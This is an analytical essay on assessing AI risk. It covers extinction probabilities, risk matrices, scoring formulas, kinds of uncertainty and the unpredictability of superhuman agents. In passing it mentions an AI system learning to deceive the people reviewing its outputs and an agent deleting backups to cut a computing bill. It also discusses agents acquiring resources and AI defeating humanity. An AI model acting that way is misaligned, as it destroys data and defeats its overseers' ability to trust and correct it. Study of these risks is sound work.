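The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of arriving at a probability and argue that none works here. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no set of past cases similar enough to extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics, but nobody has such a theory of how AI will affect society. The third way is personal judgement, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

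Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on other questions helps, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes forecasters who exaggerate small risks. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If none of 100 possible disasters occurs, a forecaster who gave each a 1% chance gets a total penalty of 0.01, the same as for a single 10% forecast of something that doesn't happen. A forecaster who gave each a 0.01% chance gets almost no penalty, so the two scores are nearly the same even though the estimates differ by a factor of 100.

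The tournament's designers accept much of this. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. The designers wanted to improve the method, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not rely on its results. They argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. They preferred policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

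People who defend the numbers reply that a decision depends on a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and would halve the chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion. Judged by expected loss, the rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 2%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody in it has said so. Writing the number down lets other people question it. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) makes a similar general case for stating and updating likelihoods whenever people have to act under uncertainty. Grey and Segerie hold that even subjective estimates are important inputs to policy, although nobody has access to an objective probability of doom.

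The reply is correct, but the decision in the example implies only that the chance is below 2%, and only if the government was weighing expected losses. The government might instead have rejected the rule because it would restrict free speech. A government can also justify some precautions without deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is. For example, it can buy better protection for hospital computers if that pays for itself by stopping ordinary criminals.

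By the same arithmetic, the disagreement matters only when the threshold for adopting a rule falls between the estimates. If one group puts the probability of a disaster at 1% and another at 10%, both should accept a rule that is worthwhile above 0.1% and reject one that is worthwhile only above 50%. Something similar happened in the tournament. The specialists and superforecasters disagreed widely about AI risk, but Hadshar and the Institute found that both groups would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers to be divided among the dangers.

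Jackson and colleagues also point out that two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same defences in the same order, which is all that someone choosing between defences needs. But a law that made a developer stop when the risk passed 1% would need an estimate accurate enough to show whether the risk was above or below 1%, and nobody can yet provide one for the largest AI harms.

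## How are severity and likelihood combined into one ranking?

One way to decide which hazard to deal with first is to rank hazards by expected loss, the probability of each harm multiplied by its size. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO's guidelines advise organisations to do this and to spend on safeguards in proportion to expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick objected that this method can equate a rare disaster with a common nuisance. But expected loss is at least a real quantity, so an expected loss of $2 million is twice one of $1 million.

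Spending in proportion to expected loss can waste money. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs a country $100 million a year and wrong diagnoses by AI cost $20 million. If another $1 million would prevent either 1% of the fraud, saving $1 million, or half of the wrong diagnoses, saving $10 million, it should go to preventing wrong diagnoses, even though they are the smaller risk.

Few organisations have figures like these. Murphy and Matthews (2026) write in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that organisations rely heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact. Organisations usually combine the two scores by looking up the pair in a table or multiplying them.

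### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high, that is set before any hazard is placed in it. The World Health Organization uses matrices for outbreaks and drinking water, and many companies use them in areas as different as building projects and fraud.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a risk matrix for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors estimate how likely a scenario is to cause a given level of harm within a stated period, such as one or five years. The matrix has six severity levels and nine likelihood levels, and it assigns each pair a risk level from 0 to 9. The table shows the five highest likelihood levels.

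| Likelihood | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Wisakanto and colleagues use wide probability bands because an exact probability for something that has never happened would be falsely precise. If several scenarios involve the same part of a system, they report the highest risk level rather than the average, so that mild scenarios don't lower the rating when one is serious. The maximum is the same whether one scenario reaches level 7 or fifty do, so they also publish the number of scenarios in each cell.

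The severity levels have equivalents in money, lost jobs and other kinds of harm, but these don't always match. At most levels a death corresponds to $10 million. At that rate the fourth level would start at $400 billion, but it starts at $40 billion, so an assessor who grades by money can reach it with a tenth of the harm. The threshold for lost jobs falls from 12 million people at the fourth level to 15,000 at the fifth, which is presumably a misprint.

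MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots the Delphi study's 24 risks on a chart that looks like a matrix, with expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. But expected severity also depends on likelihood, because it averages the possible levels of harm, weighted by how probable experts thought each one was. The two axes therefore largely measure the same thing, and the chart has no separate corner for improbable but very severe risks.

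### Cox's critique

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox analyzed these tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. One reason is that a single cell can contain very different risks. In the AI matrix above, the cell for 3.5 million to 500 million deaths at odds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 has a risk level of 6, but the expected number of deaths within it ranges from 350 to 500,000.

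A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a company calls a fault frequent if it happens more than 50 times a year and severe if each incident costs more than $50,000. It rates a fault high if it is both frequent and severe, medium if it is only one of the two, and low if it is neither.

| Fault | Incidents a year | Cost of each | Rating | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
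| Billing assistant overcharges a client | 70 | $5,000 | Medium | $350,000 |
| Coding assistant breaks a client's website | 40 | $35,000 | Low | $1,400,000 |
| Sales agent agrees to a bad contract | 5 | $70,000 | Medium | $350,000 |

The company would fix the website fault last, although it costs twice as much as the other two faults together. A coin toss would rank the website fault above the billing fault half the time, but the matrix never does. This is what Cox meant by calling matrices "worse than useless" for some sets of risks. It happens when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more frequent faults tend to cost less each time. The fault with the highest total cost may then be moderately frequent and moderately severe, and miss both thresholds.

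In practice, severity and likelihood are often negatively correlated. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that people work hardest to prevent the most serious hazards, which makes those hazards rare. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks graded under an American military standard. A leak that spills an ounce five times an hour, or about 52 pounds a week, gets a medium score, while one that spills 10 pounds once a week gets a high score.

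Vatanpour and colleagues looked for such reversals in Canadian data on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), yet every infection that the matrix rated medium posed more risk than those it rated low. Risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers could produce a reversal only by inventing additional cases from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. Their matrix probably ranked the infections well partly because most of its bands covered a factor of ten, so a step up in severity could offset a step down in frequency, as it does in multiplication.

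The likelihood bands in the AI matrix also cover a factor of ten, but its severity bands are much wider, so it is easy to find cases where the hazard with the higher expected toll gets the lower risk level. A 20% chance of 1,000 deaths has an expected toll of 200 deaths and gets a risk level of 7. A 1-in-2,000 chance of 4 million deaths has an expected toll of 2,000 deaths but gets a 6. Extra caution about catastrophes cannot explain this, because it would raise the score of the larger disaster.

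Cox's other complaint was that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk. For example, an AI-written computer virus might usually cost $1,000 but occasionally cost $1 billion. One assessor may rate it by the usual damage and another by the worst case. Wisakanto and colleagues reduce this problem by letting assessors record several pairs of severity and likelihood for one scenario.

### Multiplying in more factors

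Engineers often add a third factor, how hard a failure is to notice, because people can stop a fault before it hurts anyone if they notice it in time. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each step of a process could fail and score each failure for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability. They then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies the method to AI in hospitals. One failure in its example is fairly rare (3), serious (8) and very hard to detect (10), which gives a risk priority number of 240.

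A trivial failure that is common and equally hard to detect could also score 240, as 8 × 3 × 10. The scores are also not proportional to what they measure. The lowest occurrence score is for failure rates below 0.01% and the highest is for rates above 5%, so a failure with ten times the score may be more than 500 times as frequent. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy report that itself uses risk priority numbers, says that multiplying such ratings "lacks formal validity" and that a higher number does not necessarily mean a higher risk.

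A ranking can also count detectability twice if its likelihood score is for harm and not just for a fault, because that score already includes the chance that nobody catches the fault in time.

The chipmaker NVIDIA uses a formula with five factors, which Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) set out in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*:

$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability})$$

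Frequency gets a score from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors gets 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher scores for harms that last longer, start faster, or are harder to detect or predict. The total runs from 1 to 64. The formula doesn't measure how many people are hurt or how badly, so a permanent injury to one person can score the same as a million deaths.

Rare harms also score low. Suppose an AI system helps someone release a deadly virus. Even if the harm is permanent, instantaneous, undetectable and random, a very low probability limits the score to 1 × 4 × 4, or 16. Suppose also that a translation program often makes small slips that someone corrects moments later. If the slips are frequent (4), brief but instantaneous (0.5 + 2), hard to detect (1) and evenly spread (1), they score 4 × 2.5 × 2, or 20, and rank above the virus.

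Simkin and colleagues say that the exact score of a single risk means little and that they want to compare risks. That is a good reason not to treat a score of 40 as twice as bad as a score of 20, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the virus, where the comparison itself is wrong.

*CORTEX* (2025), another scoring system for AI, starts by multiplying likelihood and impact scores of up to 5 and later adjusts the result for other factors. It bases likelihood on how often a type of incident has been reported in the AI Incident Database, which is a poor guide to harms from new capabilities. A new kind of risk may score only 1 or 2 for likelihood, which would limit its initial score to 10 out of 25, however severe the possible damage.

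### Averaging levels of severity

Scales such as "minor, moderate, severe" are ordinal, meaning they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. *AI Harmonics* (2025) reasonably defends them for AI on the grounds that it may be impossible to measure the distance between a psychological harm and a financial one. However, averaging the ratings depends on those distances.

On a five-level scale like the Delphi study's, a risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm, a loss of $10 million, has an average level of 3. So does a risk with equal chances of level 1, no loss, and level 5, a loss of $100 billion. But the second risk's expected loss is $50 billion, 5,000 times the first's. Averaging the levels treats the steps from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5 as equal, although the first step adds $10 million to the loss and the second adds $99.99 billion.

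The Delphi study ranked its risks by average severity level, weighted by likelihood, which can give two risks the same score even when their expected losses differ. AI with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers or states tie at 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. Even if every catastrophe cost only the minimum of $100 billion, that difference of 4.9 percentage points would add $4.9 billion to the first risk's expected loss. For the averages to tie, the experts must have given competition higher chances of harm at some levels below catastrophe, but these add much less to expected loss. Severe harms stop at $10 billion, so an extra 10 percentage points at that level would add at most $1 billion.

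The average hides a difference between dangerous capabilities and the other top-scoring risk. That difference does not establish that dangerous capabilities are the greater risk, because the confidence intervals overlap and one kind of catastrophe could be far larger than the other. The average also puts false information, at 3.44, close to the top scores, although its chance of catastrophe is only 12.8%.

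Changes in the average are just as hard to interpret. With pragmatic mitigations, average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, which seems small, but the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by almost half. Saeri and colleagues report both measures. The chance of reaching a given level has the advantage of not depending on how far apart the levels are.

### Should extreme harms dominate the ranking?

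Replacing crude scores with expected losses corrects these errors, but the largest harms can then outweigh everything else. Bostrom accepts this result and argues that, given 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives, even a one-in-100-million cut in the chance of extinction outweighs almost any other project. On this view, neglecting existential risk because the probabilities are small would be a mistake, like leaving a nuclear reactor without a containment building because meltdowns are rare.

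Critics object that anyone can justify anything this way. Suppose someone asks for money to prevent an outlandish disaster, and the chance of success is one in a trillion. If 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, the expected benefit is still 10,000 lives. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. No evidence could distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance from one a thousand times smaller, or show that the project would not make the disaster slightly more likely, so the ranking would depend on a made-up number.

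*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that learns to deceive the people who review its outputs. It rates the severity as "catastrophic" and the occurrence as "low but non-zero", and concludes that the resulting extreme score justifies significant investment in measuring and reducing the risk. However, "low but non-zero" could describe a probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion at the first probability and $100 at the second. Spending on better measurement is therefore easier to defend than spending on expensive safeguards straight away.

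The objection is weaker against AI risk as a whole than against outlandish disasters. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for near or total extinction by 2100 comes to about 30 million expected deaths among people alive today. Critics can still doubt the 0.38% and ask how much a particular project would reduce it. A large risk doesn't make every proposal to reduce it worthwhile, and the effect of one research grant may be as hard to estimate as the chance that the mugger keeps his promise.

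Some people would ignore any probability below a threshold, such as one in a million. This defeats the mugger's argument, but the result depends on how finely assessors divide the risk. If 1,000 companies each run a one-in-2-million risk of causing a catastrophe, each can ignore its own share, although together they run a risk of about one in 2,000. The threshold therefore has to apply to the total. Another kind of threshold is based on evidence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends numerical estimates for AI risks that people can model, and carefully described scenarios where the margin of error would be unacceptably large. A scenario can still persuade a government to act without supplying a probability that could be multiplied by 10<sup>16</sup>.

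Another reply is to cap the loss. If no harm can count for more than the 8 billion people now alive, Bostrom's one-in-100-million reduction in existential risk is worth 80 lives instead of 100 million. Any scale with a top level has such a cap, and a low cap produces strange rankings. With a cap of 1 million deaths, a 2% chance of losing 1 million people counts as worse than a 1% chance of losing everyone.

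It seems better to leave irreversible harms out of the common ranking and limit their probability instead. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, which may not be possible after an irreversible or global harm. Aviation already has such limits, and Wisakanto and colleagues cite one that requires the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Less serious harms could still be ranked for funding by expected loss.

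A limit still requires an estimate of probability, but the size of the disaster matters less because engineers don't have to decide whether extinction is a thousand or a million times as bad as a plane crash. Someone also has to choose the limit and publish it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) scored five AI companies on whether they had attached probabilities to the outcomes they would tolerate. xAI scored 75%, OpenAI scored 10%, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta scored 0%.

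## What does it mean to call a hazard unpredictable?

A limit on the probability of a harm is useful only if someone can estimate that probability, and people often say that AI hazards are too unpredictable for this. They may mean any of five things, because an assessor may be unable to foresee:

- whether a harm will occur (AI-assisted hackers may or may not black out a country this decade);
- when it will occur (a company that lets an AI agent make its payments can expect a costly mistake eventually, but not on a particular day);
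- what form it will take (criminals will certainly use AI to cheat people, but nobody can list next year's scams);
- how large it will be (a faulty update to a popular model might affect a thousand people or a hundred million);
- that such a harm is possible at all.

A hazard may be easy to predict in one respect and hard in another. Geologists are confident that a large earthquake will strike California again and can say roughly what it would destroy, but they cannot predict the year. The precautions needed depend on what is unknown. A hospital that does not know when hackers will attack needs to keep its backups constantly up to date. If it also does not know what form the attack will take, it needs a safeguard that works against every kind, such as printed drug charts.

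Events that are individually unpredictable can also have a predictable total. Nobody can predict which patients the medical chatbot in the earlier example will injure, but if its errors occur at random, the number injured each year will almost always stay within a fairly narrow range.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Some things are hard to foresee because of chance, and others because people lack knowledge. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, gave the example of an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that there are three red balls for every black one. Another knows only that both colours are there, so he has to bet as if the chances were even. Neither can predict the next ball, but the second man could improve his forecast by counting the balls, while the first already knows the ratio.

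The difference matters over many draws. Suppose the second man thinks the urn is equally likely to hold three reds to one black or the reverse, and someone draws 100 times, putting the ball back each time. He expects 50 red balls on average, but the actual number will almost certainly be near 75 or near 25. Chance variation tends to even out, but a mistake about the urn affects every draw in the same way.

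Chatbots are unpredictable both because of chance and because of what testers don't know. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. A tester who asks a question 1,000 times and gets 20 dangerous answers knows the rate is about 2%, but still can't predict the next answer. Testers also don't know how a chatbot will respond to a kind of question nobody has tried, but they can learn more by testing it further.

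The line between chance and ignorance is blurry. Knight pointed out that someone with complete knowledge would have certainties instead of probabilities. A pinball, for example, obeys the laws of motion, but the research group AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the width of an atom has grown more than 200 million times, to the width of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so nobody, however intelligent, can predict its path beyond those 12 bounces.

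### Measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty

Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the chance of throwing a six from the fact that a die has six equal faces. An insurer has to estimate the chance of a house fire by counting the fires in similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has to rely on judgement, because the decision is too unlike any other for either method to work. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind that people cannot measure.

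The distinction determines whether a company can plan for its losses. A bank that knows how much it loses to fraud in a typical year can treat the loss as a cost, like rent, but it can't do this for losses from the first AI system that outperforms all its staff. Knight thought the difference was one of degree, because no two cases are exactly alike and none is entirely unique. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect object to estimates of the probability of extinction from AI because that event would be close to unique.

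Many statisticians reject Knight's distinction. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* reports that Bayesians hold that subjective probability is the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes, and that it can represent both chance and gaps in knowledge. Other theorists reply that we may have no firm basis for confidence in any particular probability.

The Bayesians are right that a person who has to bet will act on some number, as the man at the urn did. But that number doesn't show how easily it would change. If the first ball is red, the second man's probability for another red rises from 50% to 62.5%, and after two reds it is 70%. Someone tossing a coin known to be fair would stay at 50% however the tosses landed. Probabilities of an AI catastrophe are more like the second man's. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament raised theirs on the assumption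 that advanced AI would arrive.

Some questions have no probability for the simpler reason that nobody has defined them properly. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which covers European food safety assessment, calls the uncertainty in such cases literally unquantifiable. "How likely is AI to reduce human agency by 2030?" is one such question until someone decides what would count as a reduction.

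### Stirling's matrix

Knight was concerned with missing probabilities, but people may not know what the outcomes are either. The science policy researcher Andy Stirling built on Knight's distinction in *Keep it complex* (2010) with a matrix that sorts problems by knowledge of both probabilities and outcomes. The table uses the labels from an earlier version in Stirling's *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise* and adds an AI hazard for each cell.

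| Condition | Basis for probabilities? | Outcomes | An AI hazard | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes | Well defined | A skin-cancer program misses tumours in the kind of patient its makers tested | Testers can count the misses |
| Uncertainty | No | Well defined | AI-assisted hackers black out a country for a month | Engineers can work out what a long blackout would do, but have no comparable attacks to count |
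| Ambiguity | Yes | Poorly defined or disputed | People turn to AI companions instead of friends | It already happens, but people disagree about whether it is a harm |
| Ignorance | No | Poorly defined | Millions of AI agents deal with one another and cause some new kind of harm | Nobody can list the outcomes, let alone their probabilities |

Ambiguity is an odd kind of unpredictability because it can remain even when an event is certain. *Risky Advice*, Stirling's newspaper article in The New Dawn, gives the examples of nuclear power, genetically modified food and the Iraq War, all of which were definitely happening. Similarly, a perfect forecast of how many people will have AI companions in 2030 would not settle whether the companions are bad for them.

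Stirling complains that experts treat all four conditions as risk because politicians want a single answer. As evidence, Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave a tiny range of uncertainty or none, yet together their results could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. Outside the "risk" cell, Stirling wants advisers to present several reasonable interpretations, each with its assumptions. The Bank of England already publishes the reasons its committee members disagree about interest rates. When people face ignorance, they can at least ask how easily they could reverse a decision, and keep alternatives going in case the decision turns out badly.

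A hazard can also move between categories. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness* describes how an outbreak may look like a manageable risk at one moment and a matter of ignorance at another. If a hospital buys a new kind of camera, its skin-cancer program moves from risk towards uncertainty until someone retests the program. New knowledge does not always move a hazard towards risk. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* notes that it can undermine what people thought they knew.

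### Unknown to whom?

Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, popularised a similar distinction in 2002 between "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". Known unknowns are questions that people know they cannot answer, such as how often hackers will attack power grids. Unknown unknowns are questions nobody has thought to ask, which Stirling would call ignorance. *Uncertainty in and around biophysical modelling* places both on a spectrum that also includes things people only suspect they do not know.

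The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb defines a black swan as an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme effect, and seems explainable afterwards. The name comes from the birds that Europeans believed impossible until they saw them in Australia. Whether an event qualifies depends on the observer. In Taleb's example, a farmer feeds a turkey every day, and each meal makes the turkey more confident that the farmer is a friend. The slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, who expects it.

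Some people may foresee a hazard that others call unpredictable. Stirling notes that when the gases that damage the ozone layer still seemed harmless, official assessments did not list the damage as a possible risk, though dissenters gave early warnings. Similarly, a few of the AI Risk Repository's source documents described risks from interacting AI agents before the repository had a category for them. Whom a company consulted therefore matters when it says that nobody could have foreseen a harm.

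Some safeguards work even against harms nobody expected. Grey and Segerie recommend releasing systems in stages, so that such a harm reaches fewer people, and using several layers of defence, so that it meets another barrier if one fails.

### Klinke and Renn's six classes

A government cannot decide what to do about a hazard just from knowing that it is hard to predict. In *Prometheus Unbound*, Klinke and Renn (1999) tried to connect predictability to policy. They judged hazards by eight criteria: the amount of damage, its probability, the remaining uncertainty, how widely the damage spreads (ubiquity), how long it lasts (persistence), whether anyone can undo it (reversibility), how long it takes to appear (delay), and how much public conflict it provokes (mobilisation). These criteria can combine in very many ways, so Klinke and Renn kept six combinations that were extreme in some way and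 named them after Greek myths.

The AI examples in the table are illustrations that apply the definitions, and some are debatable.

| Class | Pattern | Klinke and Renn's examples | Main advice | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Great damage, low probability | Nuclear power, dams | Reduce the possible damage and make systems more resilient | A well-tested program that controls a chemical plant |
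| Cyclops | Great damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes, nuclear early warning systems | Study the probability and guard against surprises | AI-assisted attacks on power grids |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Sudden climate shifts, some genetic engineering | Take precautions, limit use and do more research | Large markets run by AI agents |
| Pandora's box | Both uncertain, with widespread and lasting damage | Long-lived organic pollutants | Develop substitutes and contain the source | Public release of a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has measured |
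| Cassandra | Great damage, high probability, long delay | Human-caused climate change | Make institutions take long-term responsibility | Doctors slowly lose skills that they hand over to AI |
| Medusa | Little damage, low probability, great public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Build trust and involve the people affected | An accurate X-ray program that patients distrust |

The myths help explain the classes. A Cyclops has only one eye, and with a Cyclops hazard we can see the damage but not its probability. Pythia, the oracle at Delphi, gave warnings that nobody could interpret with confidence. Cassandra foretold disaster correctly, but no one took her seriously. Cassandra and Medusa hazards are fairly predictable, but the public worries too little about the former and too much about the latter.

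Klinke and Renn expected hazards to change class as people learned about them. Research might move a chemical from Pandora's box to Pythia, then to Cyclops once scientists can estimate the damage, and to Damocles once they find that the probability is low. The aim is to reach a "normal" area where ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is enough. An AI hazard can easily move the other way, because a developer may add new abilities to a system that testers had only just begun to understand. In *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, Klinke and Renn (2006) related the scheme to systemic risks, meaning those whose effects spread well beyond the area where they begin. The effects of many AI hazards spread in this way.

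The scheme works best when experts agree. For the risk that people lose control of AI, a superforecaster from the tournament might choose Damocles, a worried specialist might choose Cassandra, and someone who thinks the whole idea is confused might choose Medusa. The scheme's advice would then range from urgent long-term action to reassuring the public. Klinke and Renn proposed Delphi studies and public deliberation for disputed cases, but AI experts have tried structured discussion and still disagreed widely. Until they agree, Cyclops may be the most honest choice for this hazard, since they mainly dispute its probability.

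### Accidents without a broken part

Klinke and Renn assumed that research would usually make a hazard more predictable. Two arguments suggest that there is a limit to how predictable research can make some AI hazards. The sociologist Charles Perrow made one of them in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In Chin's summary, Perrow argued that accidents are inherent in systems that are both highly complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that are hard to trace, and in a tightly coupled one, trouble in one part quickly reaches the others. Small faults can then combine into a disaster that nobody expected.

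Suppose a hospital uses one AI program to schedule operations based on how much blood is in stock, and another to order blood based on how many operations are scheduled. A delivery arrives late, so the first program postpones some operations. The second then orders less blood, which leads the first to postpone more. Both programs work as their makers intended, and testing each separately would reveal nothing wrong. If they update once a week, a nurse may notice in time, but if they update every minute, they may postpone all of the month's operations before anyone looks.

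*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this tradition to AI, suggests why such accidents come as a surprise. Designers who foresee a failure will probably redesign the system, so the accidents that still happen tend to be unforeseen. This is only partly true, because companies also leave known faults in place when repairs are expensive or a competitor is about to release a product.

We can predict from Perrow's argument that accidents will happen, but not how often or how severe they will be. The argument also applies only to systems with the right structure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that anyone who applies it to a particular AI deployment has to explain which interactions are relevant. A chatbot that answers one person's questions and isn't connected to other software has little of that structure.

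Engineers can guard against these accidents without foreseeing each chain of events. In systems safety, the discipline that *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends, they identify dangerous states of the whole system and either design them out or make sure the system recovers from them. At the hospital, the dangerous state is having no blood for emergencies. A reserve that neither program can count or use would protect patients from the loop above and from others nobody has imagined.

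### Predicting a more capable agent

The other argument concerns AI systems that are more capable than people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) held that existing models of the future will stop working once such systems exist. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, but the form of what came next seemed unforeseeable to him.

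Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argued by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. A person who could do so could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

The proof does not rule out every kind of prediction. Someone can predict many of an expert's decisions without having the expert's skill. For example, a weak chess player can predict a strong player's move when only one move is legal. Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can be better than chance. People can also use tools, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits its claim to predictions made "without machine aid". The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not work out its moves in their heads,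 but an exact copy of the program under the same conditions could have produced them. The conditions are much harder to copy for an AI agent that deals with the outside world.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program will show a particular behaviour. Engineers can still prove that one particular program is safe in some respect. A system's large-scale behaviour may also be predictable even when its details are not. Yampolskiy describes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some systems whose details can be learned only by running them.

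An intelligent agent's actions can be hard to predict even when their outcome is easier to predict. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a chess game between Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell them apart by their moves, and could only guess the best move for each. But anyone who knows that Kasparov is the stronger player can predict that he will probably win.

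That prediction comes from knowing that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it, not from adding up forecasts of his moves. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make, and a machine picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The spectator's forecasts of the next move are the same for both, but the spectator should expect Kasparov to win and the machine to lose. As a player gets stronger, spectators become more sure of the result even though they are less sure of the next move.

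An agent more intelligent than humans can still be predictable in some ways. Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggested that one might predict a future shaped by superintelligence from the values its creators give it. If several such systems compete, economics may help too. The laws of physics also rule some things out, as the scientist Michael Nielsen argued. Some steps, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any goal, so people who don't know a capable agent's ultimate goal might still expect it to take them.

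Much of the worry remains despite the chess example. Spectators know the goal of chess because the rules define it, but the developers of an AI system may not know exactly what goal it has learned. Even someone who knows the goal can predict only the final result. A spectator who knows that Kasparov will win still knows little about whether his queen will survive. Similarly, a company that tells an AI agent to reduce its computing bill may correctly expect a smaller bill without expecting the agent to delete its backups. Yampolskiy's point that most routes to a desirable result have bad side effects is more useful here than the proof.

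The argument also helps to answer the common demand to explain exactly how an AI system could defeat humanity. A beginner who plays Kasparov will lose without being able to predict the winning move, but the beginner has good evidence that Kasparov is stronger and wants to win. Without comparable evidence about an AI system's abilities and goals, the argument gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. It only gives a reason not to treat our inability to describe one as evidence of safety.

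Yampolskiy concluded that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, though safer AI remains achievable. That impossibility does not follow from unpredictable decisions alone. Nobody could foresee Deep Blue's moves, but they endangered no one because of the limited actions open to it. Yudkowsky (2015) makes this distinction in *Cognitive uncontainability*. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over.

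Developers can make an agent's harms more predictable by restricting what it can do, even if they can't predict its decisions. An agent that can only suggest payments cannot empty a bank account by itself, although it may still persuade someone to do so. Restrictions become less reliable as an agent gains access to email, money and other people's software, because nobody can list everything it could do with them. No agent, however capable, can calculate a pinball's path for long. But as a commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* observed, the better an agent can control outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. A skilled player does not need to know where the ball will be in 12 bounces, because they can usually hit it again before then.

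## How well have AI capabilities and behaviour been predicted?

Developers can very accurately predict a language model's training loss, an overall measure of how well it predicts text. They have a mixed record at predicting which abilities a model will have, and they know much less about how it will behave in untested situations. Most hazards depend on abilities and behaviour, so forecasts of training loss are the least useful for judging danger.

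### Training loss

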